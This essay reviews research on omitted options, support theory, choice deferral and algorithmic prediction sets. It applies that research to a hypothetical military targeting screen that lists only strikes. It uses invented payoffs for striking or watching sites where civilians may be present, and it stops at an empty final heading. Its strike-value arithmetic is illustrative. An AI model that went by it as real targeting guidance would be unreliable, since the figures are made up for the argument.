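In Klein's account, an expert's first option is usually good because it comes from the expert's own reading of the situation. When a screen lists strikes, the software supplies the first option instead. The officer may then check only whether the strike would work, even if watching the site would be better. Fire commanders do well by stopping at the first workable option, but an officer who does the same with this list could stop searching too soon.

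Gettys describes two relevant experiments, though neither involved experienced commanders. In one, students tried to identify an unknown place from clues, such as that it had unusual smells and that most people stayed only a short time. Students whose first suggestion was "bakery" were more likely to add places such as restaurants and flower shops, while those given "dump" were more likely to add chemical plants and public toilets. This bias nearly disappeared among students who thought of a place that fitted the clues for a different reason. A suggestion also made little difference if it was the kind that most people thought of anyway. This last result suggests that listing strikes might change little if officers would think of them first anyway.

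The other experiment also used the parking problem. Students worked in pairs in separate rooms and saw each other's ideas on a computer, but each believed the ideas came from an experimental artificial intelligence program. Each pair produced 41 per cent more actions than two students working without any exchange. About two thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations of ideas the other student had sent, and these were no better than the originals. An officer who starts from a list of strikes might similarly come up with a smaller bomb or a later hour for the same strike. Either could spare civilians, but the officer would still not have considered leaving the site alone.

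## Experiments on causes and explanations left off a list

A list can leave out explanations as well as actions. Suppose the software gives no score for site A, and an analyst has to judge from drone video who is using the building. Several men carry long objects inside at dusk. They could be fighters with rifles, farmers with tools or aid workers with tent poles. Misreadings of such scenes have preceded real strikes on civilians. If the analyst's form offers only "armed group" and "other", the analyst may give "other" less weight than the possibilities it covers deserve together.

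Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge explanations left off a list, mostly using cases of broken-down cars and hospital patients. They can measure errors here more exactly than they can with forgotten actions, because if exactly one explanation is true, the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. When a researcher deletes an explanation from the list, its probability should move to the residual, the catch-all category for everything unlisted.

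### A car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

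Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. One group of 93 saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The answers of people who saw the full tree show how much "all other problems" should have received on a pruned one. The researchers later repeated the task with garage mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

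| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The missing branches covered familiar problems. Students who saw the full tree attributed 26.4 per cent of failures to the battery, more than to any other branch. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were all missing, students attributed a smaller share of failures to "all other problems" than the battery alone had received on the full tree. An analyst may therefore not give enough weight to an obvious explanation when the form omits it.

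Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. This seems a little harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics gave the residual about half of what it should have received, and the students about 30 per cent. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree, so the comparison is rough.

A second study produced the same pattern. People who saw a pruned fault tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. If analysts behave the same way, a form that lists few innocent explanations could make them less worried about a mistake of any kind.

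People judged a branch much the same whether the tree only named it or listed its individual faults. But they blamed the same faults for about 30 per cent more failures when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. Someone designing a form could therefore push analysts toward either answer by dividing "civilians" into several occupations or "armed group" into several militias.

### Why the residual gets too little

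One possible reason is that readers assume whoever drew the tree included the main causes, which would often be sensible. An officer may assume the same about targeting software. People may also fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't mention. Or the categories may be ambiguous, so that people put a cause from a missing branch under a remaining branch. At site A, an analyst might recognise the men as farmers who carry rifles to guard their crops, find no line for them and tick "armed group".

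Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these three explanations against each other. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and looked separately at which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into branches. Credibility explained none of the error, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain. The error depended mainly on which causes came to mind, and unclear categories made it worse. Warning officers not to trust the software would therefore not address the main cause.

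People who know a subject also underestimate the causes missing from a list. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Dubé-Rioux and Russo found that hospitality managers gave too little weight to the residual category. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), Ofir found that more knowledgeable people made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

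Ofir also found a problem with the obvious remedy of asking people to think of more causes. People asked for more reasons for a fault gave the residual a smaller share than people asked for fewer. Finding many reasons was harder, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. In further experiments, this difficulty swayed people who knew little, while people who knew more relied on the reasons they had found. Asking a new analyst for ten innocent explanations of the men at site A could therefore make such explanations seem less likely, although the same request might help an experienced analyst.

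### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such errors. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

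P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. When B, C and D disappear into a residual, "not A", people don't add up the support for each. They form an overall impression, which is usually weaker:

s(not A) = w × [s(B) + s(C) + s(D)]

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 1, people give the unlisted explanations full credit, and at 0 they ignore them.

For site A, let support be 6 for an armed group, 3 for farmers, 2 for aid workers and 1 for a family. If the form lists all four and the analyst divides 100 per cent among them in proportion to their support, the armed group gets 6/12, or 50 per cent. If the form packs the other three into "not hostile" and w is 0.5, the armed group gets

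6 / (6 + 0.5 × 6) = 67%

The evidence about the site is the same in both cases.

Checking that an analyst's estimates for "hostile" and "not hostile" add up to 100 per cent would not catch this error, because an analyst who says 67 per cent for the first should say 33 per cent for the second. The error becomes visible only if different analysts each judge one of the four explanations against everything else. The formula then gives 67 per cent for the armed group, 40 for farmers, 29 for aid workers and 15 for a family, a total of about 151 per cent.

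A single weight can also hide which explanation people neglect. In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (1999), Brenner and Koehler give each unlisted explanation its own weight. If the weights were 0.7 for farmers, 0.4 for aid workers and 0.1 for a family, the residual would still have a support of 3 and the armed group would still get 67 per cent. But the analyst would have almost ignored the possibility of a family, and overlooking that may do the most harm.

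Brenner and Koehler use an election to suggest how such neglect might arise. Someone judging whether a popular incumbent will win may think of reasons the incumbent might lose, such as a scandal, without considering why each challenger might win. Similarly, an analyst could look for signs that the men aren't fighters without asking what farmers would look like at dusk.

### Doctors and their patients

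Trained professionals make the same error on problems from their own work. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short account of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half judged a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent.

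Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 per cent. The probability they gave gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one. Listing the specific possibilities within a general category is called unpacking. Here it roughly halved the probability doctors gave gastroenteritis, without adding any facts about the patient.

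The group averages give a rough idea of how large w is in practice. A comparison of the odds people gave the unlisted possibilities with the odds they gave the same possibilities on a full list puts w at about 0.19 for the students on both pruned trees, 0.35 for the mechanics and 0.45 for the Stanford doctors. With those weights, the armed group at site A would get 84, 74 and 69 per cent instead of 50. The tasks differed too much to show that doctors are better than mechanics at allowing for unlisted possibilities. Still, a weight of 0.5 isn't an extreme assumption.

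Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 for living between one and ten years, and 69 for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the averages should total 100 per cent, but they total 164. No physician forgets that a patient might live for nine years, so naming an outcome must also have made it seem more important.

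Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply exaggerate the likelihood of whatever a researcher asks about. They asked some medical students how likely the same patient was to survive the hospital stay and others how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99. The total exceeded 100 per cent only when several possibilities shared the unlisted category.

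### Evidence that fits every explanation

In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) tested whether stronger evidence reduces the error. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that various college students were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major in a separate question. The researchers scattered these questions through the questionnaire and used different students' names, so that nothing prompted participants to make the probabilities add up to 100%.

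Only 7 of the 115 participants gave the four majors a total of 100 per cent or less. The average total was 142 per cent when the course was modern physics, which gives little evidence of which social science someone studies, and 218 per cent when it was statistics, which seems to fit all four. In a later experiment with 182 undergraduates, adding facts about a student that suited the social sciences in general also raised the total.

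Koehler and colleagues explain this by setting w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant and s(A) is the support for the leading explanation, so w shrinks as that support grows. When one explanation looks strong, people make less effort to think through the others.

This matters for surveillance because more video often fits several explanations. Let b be 1/12, so that w is 0.5 when the armed group has a support of 6. Suppose another hour of video shows more men coming and going, and raises support for all four explanations by half. Support for the armed group rises to 9, as does the combined support for the other three. With all four listed, the judged probability of the armed group stays at 50 per cent. With the other three packed into "not hostile", w falls to 0.25 and that probability rises from 67 to 80 per cent, so the analyst becomes more confident because of video that doesn't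 favor any explanation.

The equation fitted the experiments with college majors well. In a final experiment, people judged suspects in two crime stories, and the data couldn't rule out a constant weight. The exact form of the rule is therefore less certain than the excess.

Two changes to the question reduced that excess. One was to name the other three subjects instead of asking whether a student majored in economics "rather than another social science". When people had the least information about the student, the total was 134 per cent with the subjects named and 148 without. A line of small print naming farmers and aid workers may therefore help less than giving each its own probability. The other change was to ask what proportion of students on a course had each major, instead of how likely one student was to have it. This lowered the total from 187 to 161 per cent for statistics and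 from 157 to 111 for French literature. An analyst might likewise judge more accurately when asked how many of 100 buildings that look like building A contain fighters.

### Searching for a missing hunter

The study closest to a military operations room is about search and rescue. Planners divide a search area into segments and assign each a probability of containing the lost person, with some probability left for the "rest of the world" outside it. They update these figures as teams return without finding anyone. According to Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, searches are most often slow because the person has left the search area and planners haven't extended it soon enough.

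Hill gave 32 men with search-planning experience a map and a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. All of them first judged how likely the hunter was to be inside the search area. Half then considered five segments within the area, and the other half considered five routes by which the hunter could have left it. Everyone then judged again. On average, those who considered the routes raised the probability that the hunter was outside the area from 19 to 22 per cent, while those who considered the segments lowered it from 16 to 14 per cent.

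These changes are far smaller than those among the doctors, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect as Hill defined it. More experienced planners were no less likely to show it. The design may have kept the changes small, because people who have just given a number tend to stay near it. The planners' usual method also requires them to assign some probability to the rest of the world, which may give them practice in taking that category seriously.

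Even a modest underestimate can cause delay. Suppose each sweep of the search area has a 50 per cent chance of finding the hunter if he is there. A planner who starts with a 17 per cent chance that he is somewhere in the rest of the world, the average in Hill's study, needs three failed sweeps before that becomes more likely than the search area, while a planner who starts with 30 per cent needs two. Similarly, an analyst who starts by underestimating the chance that the men are farmers will need more contrary video before doubting that they are fighters.

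### When unpacking fails or backfires

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that naming examples of a category can make it seem less likely, which support theory predicts will never happen. They asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Some students saw the question with a plausible example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others with an implausible one, horses. Average answers across the questions were 56.2 per cent with no example, 57.3 with plausible examples and 44.6 with implausible ones.

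This is a superadditive judgment, in which a category gets a higher probability than the same category with some examples named. The students may have averaged the strength of the examples when they should have added it. A form that offered "a wedding party or some other civilians" could therefore make civilians seem less likely than one that offered just "civilians", if a wedding looked implausible in the video. Designers who list innocent explanations would do better to choose ones common in the area.

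A difference in method may explain why plausible examples made no clear difference here, despite the Stanford result. The doctors gave each diagnosis its own probability, while these students gave one number for a whole category. Separate estimates raise the total more reliably. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that earlier researchers had tested three times whether naming examples within a single category raised its estimate, and found an increase only twice. Their own evidence is also limited. It comes from a handful of questions and was weaker when they analysed it question by question.

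Two-way judgments don't always add up to 100 per cent either. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, cite an earlier study in which the totals fell below 100, and their own experiments found totals both above and below it. They propose extending support theory to cover both cases. The formula for site A is therefore a useful approximation, but the direction of its error can change with the question.

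### From missing explanations to missing actions

These experiments are strong evidence that a list affects how much weight people give to things it omits, even when those things are familiar and the people are experts. They are weaker evidence about an officer whose screen omits the option to watch. "Farmers" and "fighters" are competing explanations of who the same men are, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. Watching and striking don't compete for a share of 100 per cent in this way, and an officer can do one after the other, so there is no total from which to work out how much consideration watching should have received. The fault-tree results make it more plausible that people neglect unlisted actions, because failing to think of something could explain the neglect of both causes and actions, but they don't show how often people neglect unlisted actions.

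One experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether listing more explanations changes what people choose to do. They described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a list that also named four more serious conditions. Twenty per cent of the first group recommended the scan, compared with 32 per cent of the second. The longer list made students more willing to gather information, which suggests that naming farmers and aid workers could make an officer more willing to watch site A. But the researchers asked every student about the scan, so the students didn't have to think of that option themselves.

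The two kinds of omission can also compound each other. Suppose the payoffs are still 10 for a correct strike, minus 100 for a wrong one and 0 for doing nothing, but the evidence is stronger, with a support of 24 for an armed group and 4 for all the innocent explanations together. If the innocent explanations are listed separately, the probability of an armed group is 86 per cent and a strike is worth about minus 5.7. If they are packed together with a w of 0.5, the probability rises to 92 per cent and a strike seems to be worth about 1.5. An officer who compares a strike only with doing nothing would then strike, while one who also considers watching, with a 20 per cent chance that the target escapes, would value watching at about 7.4 and hold fire.

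## Experiments on putting off a choice

An obvious remedy for a screen that lists only strikes is to add an option to reject them all ("none of these") or to put the choice off ("wait"). Researchers call either one an explicit no-choice option. The wording matters because an officer who picks "none of these" turns down sites A, B and C, while one who picks "wait" may still strike any of them this evening.

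Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied the option to put off a choice since the early 1990s, mostly by asking students to imagine that they were shopping. Some experiments measured how often people put off choosing as the other options changed. Others tested whether people who could put off choosing preferred different products from people who had to choose.

### A second product on the shelf

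According to the standard theory of choice, someone who would accept an option should not put off choosing when a second one is added, because they can take whichever is better. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, found that people sometimes do put it off. When considering renting a flat near a campus, people were more likely to wait if the researchers added a second flat with a different rent and distance to travel. Tversky and Shafir attribute the delay to conflict, because people find it hard to weigh a lower rent against a shorter walk.

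Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, pursued the idea in seven experiments. In the first, 190 students imagined buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver, all on special sale. They could buy, collect more information or look for alternatives, and they knew that the sale items might be gone if they looked elsewhere. Some students saw a single attractive product of each kind. Others saw it next to a second product that was either about as attractive or clearly worse. Averaged over the four kinds of product, the results were:

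| On offer | Bought something | Wanted more information | Looked for other brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractive product | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| Two about equally attractive products | 48% | 9% | 43% |
| One attractive product and one clearly inferior | 73% | 8% | 18% |

Adding a second attractive product lowered purchases by 11 points (12 for the speakers), and adding an inferior one raised them by 14. Unlike Tversky and Shafir, Dhar concludes that people hesitate when they can't tell which option is better overall. Students deferred about as often when the two attractive products differed in two features as when they differed in four, although four should have made the trade-off harder.

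Students who saw two attractive products were more likely to defer by looking for other brands, but no more likely to defer by asking for information about those two. On a targeting screen, looking for other brands resembles asking the software for more targets, and asking for information resembles watching site A, so a button labelled "keep looking" could mean either.

In the second experiment, all 300 students first saw the same five products, so that an inferior product could not change their idea of what else was for sale. Adding a second attractive product again raised deferral, by 12 percentage points. Adding an inferior one lowered it by about 17 points, calculated from the published percentages, although Dhar's text gives 19. About 10 of the 17 points came from more students buying the better product, and the rest from students who bought the inferior one.

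A target list could have the same effect. Suppose A drops off the screen, leaving B, with a probability of 0.90, and C, with 0.80. B looks strong next to C, but with the payoffs used earlier, striking B is worth less than doing nothing. If officers behave like Dhar's students, listing C would make them less inclined to wait before striking B, even though C's score is no evidence about B.

But the better product in these experiments was always decent, so they don't show that people will take a bad option because it beats a worse one. Su (2023) found that people put off choices more when the options were similar, but that the strongest predictor of deferral was a low average value across the options. Officers who can see that 0.90 is too low for a strike may therefore hold off no matter how weak C is.

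*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when delay cost them money. This suggests that people may be more likely to put off a strike than a consumer purchase. But importance made no difference when one option was clearly the best, so the stakes of a strike may not lead people to delay when one target stands out.

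An officer may not have to choose between two strong candidates. In Dhar's fifth experiment, 280 students considered options such as cassette tapes and elective courses. Deferral rose by 18 points when a second attractive option appeared and students could take only one. When they could take both, deferral was slightly lower than with a single option. An aircraft with two bombs can attack both A and B, so an officer with two strong candidates might strike both without hesitating.

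Deferral also depended on how students examined the options. When they first rated every feature of two attractive options, deferral rose by 17 points, apparently because the options then seemed closer in merit. When they first put a dollar value on individual features, deferral fell by 15 points. Someone using software that reduces each site to one score has much less weighing up to do, and might find it easier to pick a target and less tempting to wait.

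In Dhar's study, offering students a no-choice option did little to make them think beyond the products listed. Thirty of the students thought aloud while choosing, and they could always choose neither product. When the two products were about equally attractive, only about one thought in 20 concerned anything else. Adding only a "wait" option to a list of strikes may therefore not prompt users to consider jamming or calling the ground troops.

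### Replications

Much of this evidence now looks shaky. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2022) reexamined the published data and ran 40 new experiments with 26,703 participants. They tested whether people defer more when two options conflict than when they see only one option, or when one of the two is better in every respect. Their results cast doubt on both effects, and they conclude that researchers have yet to show a robust link between conflict and deferral.

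The re-examination weakens the prediction about B and C, which rests on the same kind of comparison. The prediction is still worth testing on officers, but nobody should design a screen around it. The re-examination also weakens the common worry that people will press a wait button whenever two strikes are hard to choose between.

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) asked 287 family physicians in Ontario about a patient with chronic hip pain. The patient was already due to be referred to a surgeon, and the physicians had to decide whether to start a new drug as well. Those who could choose between two similar drugs were 19 percentage points less likely to start a drug than those who had only one to consider. Neurologists and neurosurgeons ranking patients for surgery showed a similar pattern. So did 41 members of the provincial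 parliament, who were more likely to keep every hospital open when two hospitals rather than one were up for closure.

Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, repeated the hip-pain problem with 190 physicians and found no difference. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the original result. They randomly assigned 402 American physicians to see either one or at least two alternatives to an existing plan. Those shown one alternative chose it in 44 per cent of decisions, and those shown more chose one of them in 62 per cent.

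One of Altinger and colleagues' two scenarios is unusually close to a targeting screen. A patient with back pain asks for more oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician starts to order it, an alert suggests one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. When the alert listed one drug, 30.5 per cent of physicians switched. When it listed two, three or four, 55, 59 and 55 per cent did. Careless answers can't explain the whole jump, because if physicians chose at random, adding a second drug would raise the share who switch only from a half to two thirds. The researchers suggest that physicians may have taken the larger number of similar drugs as an implicit recommendation.

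If that is right, how many options the software lists for each kind of action could matter as much as whether it lists "wait". A list of three strikes and one "wait" might steer officers toward striking, while a list of one strike, "watch for six hours", "jam" and "detain" might steer them away from it. But the comparison is loose, because the physicians' alternatives were near-identical drugs, while watching, jamming and detaining are different actions.

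### Which option wins when people must choose

The option to put off a choice can also affect people who don't use it. Most experiments on choice require participants to pick something, and two well-known patterns in how people choose change when researchers drop that requirement.

The first is the attraction effect: people tend to choose an option more often when a new one is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Suppose site A is more likely to be military but stands next to a school, while site B is less certain but isolated. An officer might reasonably choose either. If the list also includes site C, which is as isolated as B but less likely to be military, then C is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A, and officers tend to choose B more often.

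*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) introduced the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. If an officer is offered a small bomb that may leave the building standing, a medium one, and a large one that may hit the neighbours, the officer can easily settle on the medium one.

In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Dhar and Simonson compared forced choices with choices that people could decline. A no-choice option strengthened the attraction effect and weakened the compromise effect. A plausible reason is that the middle option and the no-choice option both appeal to people who can't decide, while someone who has noticed that B beats C already has a reason to choose B. When a screen lists only strikes, some support for the medium bomb may therefore come from officers who would rather not drop any bomb. Adding "wait" would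 remove that distortion, but it could increase the unearned advantage B gets from being listed next to C.

The size of that advantage would depend on the display. *The Limits of Attraction*, by Frederick, Lee and Baskin, reports a set of studies that found no attraction effect. They point out that most demonstrations describe products by bare numbers, such as a picture quality of 7.3 and a price of $390, whereas people in a shop look at the television. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylised options. An officer watching drone video is more like the person in the shop, but a ranked list of probabilities is the kind of display on which the effect does appear.

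Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) studied the attraction effect in tasks where one option was objectively the best value. Their results suggest that the effect comes from a quick rule of thumb, which people can replace with more careful reasoning if they have time and a reason to do so.

Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that a no-choice option matters even if nobody selects it. People who can reject everything have to ask whether an option is good enough, as well as whether it is the best on offer. Site B is better than C but not good enough, because its probability of 0.90 is just below the figure of about 0.91 at which a strike breaks even in the earlier example. An officer needs that threshold only when comparing B with "no strike".

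In Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* (1995), Redelmeier recommends that doctors identify their second choice and check that the first is better. Someone who followed this advice with software that lists only strikes would compare one strike with another, not with the options the software leaves out.

### Choosing in a hurry

Dynamic targeting often leaves only minutes for a decision, and time pressure affects whether people put off a choice. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis (1999) found across five studies that time pressure made people less likely to defer when options conflicted, but not when the choice was easy. People in a hurry used simpler rules that avoid trading one feature off against another, and paid more attention to features that only one option had.

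Time pressure made people less likely to put off a choice when the options had the same drawbacks and different advantages, but not when they had the same advantages and different drawbacks. For example, if two sites were both near housing but striking them would bring different military gains, a rushed officer would be less likely to wait. If the gains were the same, but one site was next to a clinic and the other next to a market, the rush might make no difference.

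Dhar and Nowlis attribute the attention to unique features to the order in which people decide, with which option to choose coming before whether to choose at all. This is similar to the narrowing that critics fear from a strike list, and it occurred even though participants could see a no-choice option. If officers think in the same way, listing "wait" will not by itself make them consider whether to strike before they consider which site to strike. However, these studies share a premise with the work that Evangelidis and colleagues failed to reproduce, so the finding needs a new test.

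Time pressure can weaken some distortions in people's choices. In *Trying hard or hardly trying*, it reduced the compromise effect, which is the tendency to choose a middle option, and people's preference for options that are average in every respect. Officers may therefore be more likely to choose a medium bomb over a smaller or larger one when they have time to deliberate.

### Waiting as an escape

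Defenders of a strike-only screen can object that a visible "wait" option gives people an easy way to avoid a hard decision. While an officer waits, a rocket crew may leave site A and fire on a town that evening. The officer may feel less responsible for any deaths there than for a family killed in a mistaken strike.

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to equal or lesser harm that results from acting. Drawing on work by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov, Dhar argues that doing nothing appeals to people because it keeps later options open and avoids responsibility and regret for a poor choice. Dhar also suggests that the bias may grow when the available actions are about equally good.

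The objection is valid, but removing the option to wait doesn't make officers unbiased. Those who can't decide still have to choose something, and Dhar and Simonson's result suggests that some will settle on a middle option they don't want. Mistakenly waiting is also easier to correct than mistakenly striking, because an officer who waits can usually strike later, unless the target escapes, while a strike can't be undone.

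A tendency to do nothing does not always favour restraint. In the back-pain problem, the existing plan was to prescribe an opioid, so a physician who kept to it prescribed the riskier drug. Similarly, if a commander has already ordered a strike on A for noon, an officer may feel that letting it go ahead is doing nothing, and that calling it off is an act they will have to answer for.

Researchers could test whether officers press "wait" to avoid deciding or because they judge waiting to be better, by varying the chance that the target escapes. With the payoffs used earlier, waiting is better than striking A when that chance is 20 per cent, and worse when it is 70 per cent. Officers who press "wait" equally often in both cases are probably avoiding the decision. If they press it much less at 70 per cent, they are weighing the risk and using the option as intended.

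### From shops to strikes

Shopping experiments can rarely test whether people put off choices too often. Dhar told students that there were no right answers, so putting off a laptop purchase couldn't be scored as an error. The results show only that irrelevant changes to a list can make people more or less likely to wait. Site A, by contrast, either is or isn't military, so an exercise can score a decision to wait against the correct answer.

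The consequences also fall on different people. A shopper may miss a sale by waiting or end up with poor speakers by buying badly, but an officer's mistaken decision to strike or wait can kill people who had no part in it. This could make officers more reluctant to strike than students are to buy, or more reluctant to wait when their own side's troops are in danger. Officers also have training, rules of engagement and a commander who will ask for reasons. Redelmeier and Shafir described such psychological effects as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", partly because doctors can consult colleagues.

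Even among students, how often people put off a choice depended heavily on what it was about. When Dhar's fifth experiment offered only one option, 8 per cent put off a choice about Friday night and 50 per cent put off a choice about a college applicant. Both decisions were imaginary, and similar students made them in the same format. Since the rates still differed so much, they give no basis for predicting how often an officer would press "wait".

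## Experiments in which a machine limits or recommends the options

Researchers chose which options people saw in the shopping experiments, but in the experiments closest to a targeting screen, software limits the options or recommends one. Some of this work supports using short lists. Computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany have found that people can do better when an algorithm rules out most of the possible answers.

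### Answers chosen by an algorithm

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, showed distorted pictures to 2,751 people recruited online and asked them which of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or an oven, each picture contained. Software shortened the list of answers before people chose. Participants did not have to decide whether to act, so nothing on the screen corresponded to "do not strike".

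The software builds the list using a method called conformal prediction. An image classifier scores every possible answer for a picture. Researchers first run it on pictures whose answers they know (120 in this study) and note the score it gives the right answer each time. If the right answer scored at least 0.10 in 90 per cent of those pictures, the software lists every answer that scores at least 0.10 for a new picture. The list will then include the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, as long as new pictures resemble the old ones.

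Suppose similar software scored the four explanations for the men at site A, giving 0.50 to an armed group, 0.25 to farmers, 0.17 to aid workers and 0.08 to a family. With a threshold of 0.10, the list would leave out the family. The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases, so if families made up five cases in every hundred, the software could omit them every time and still include the right answer in 90 per cent of cases. If fighters changed how they moved and dressed, new cases would stop resembling the old ones and the guarantee would no longer hold.

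A high threshold gives short lists, which are easier to choose from but more often omit the right answer. To find the best threshold quickly, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. One response then gives evidence about many thresholds. This assumption cannot be checked for an individual, but on average people were more accurate with shorter lists that included the right answer, except on the easiest pictures.

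People working alone were right 76 per cent of the time, and the classifier 84.8 per cent. A later paper, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), summarises this line of work as showing that people who use such lists are more accurate than either people or the classifier alone.

The 2023 experiment also compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the list, with a lenient one, in which they could click "Other" and pick any of the remaining answers. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive threshold. In the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer when the list omitted it, but they more often gave a wrong answer when the list included the right one. Some of those mistakes would have happened in the strict version too, because people can also pick the wrong item from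 a list.

This is evidence against the idea that more freedom always helps people, and a designer could cite it in favour of a strike-only screen. But "Other" in this experiment led back to a known set of 16 answers, exactly one of which was right, and a low enough threshold would put all 16 on the screen. If the software ranks only strikes, lowering the threshold would add more strikes but never "watch A for six hours", because the software does not score that option.

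### When the list omits the right answer

A list can raise average accuracy and still cause mistakes that people would not have made without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call such mistakes counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Under the same assumption about shorter lists, this harm occurs exactly when a person's unaided answer is right and the list excludes it. Researchers can therefore estimate the harm from unaided answers, before anyone uses the system. A designer can set a limit on average harm and keep only the thresholds that satisfy it. Straitouri and colleagues used answers from two earlier studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

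An invented example shows why the trade-off matters for targeting. Suppose an analyst judging 100 sites gets 76 right alone and 90 right with a list. The list might have corrected 19 mistakes and caused 5 new ones. If all 19 corrections turn missed military sites into correct strikes, worth 10 each as before, they add 190. If all 5 new mistakes are strikes on civilian sites that the analyst would have spared, at minus 100 each, they subtract 500. The list then makes the analyst more accurate but lowers the total value of the decisions by 310.

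The studies measure only the harm done when a machine excludes a right answer to a question about what something is, so they would not count striking a military site too soon as harm.

### Actions chosen by an algorithm

In a 2025 paper, Straitouri and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player picked one burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the software let the player choose only among tiles whose scores were close to the best one. A setting called ε determined how close the scores had to be. At 0 the player could choose only the top tile, and at 1 any burning tile.

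Players did best with ε at around 0.1. They scored about 30 per cent better than people playing alone, on a measure of how few tiles caught fire. The AI agent also easily beat people playing alone, but the players with limited choices did 2.3 per cent better than the agent, so they evidently added something even with few choices left.

Every move in this game was the equivalent of a strike, and the player could not hold back. This did not disadvantage the player, because putting out a burning tile stops it from spreading and waiting would not have revealed anything useful, whereas waiting at site A may reveal a family. The software also showed the forbidden tiles in faded colours, so players could see what they were not allowed to do. By contrast, an officer with a strike-only screen is allowed to watch A but does not see that option.

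The same rule can put entirely different options on the screen depending on which actions the designer lets the software score. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent chance of escape, watching any of the three sites was worth at least 6.4, while the best strike, on A, was worth 4.5 and the other two had negative values. With ε at 0.1, software that scores only strikes shows just the strike on A, while software that scores all six actions shows the three options to watch and no strikes. The experiment therefore supports narrowing a set that already includes the good actions, but not leaving a whole kind of action out of that set.

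### Fire or withdraw

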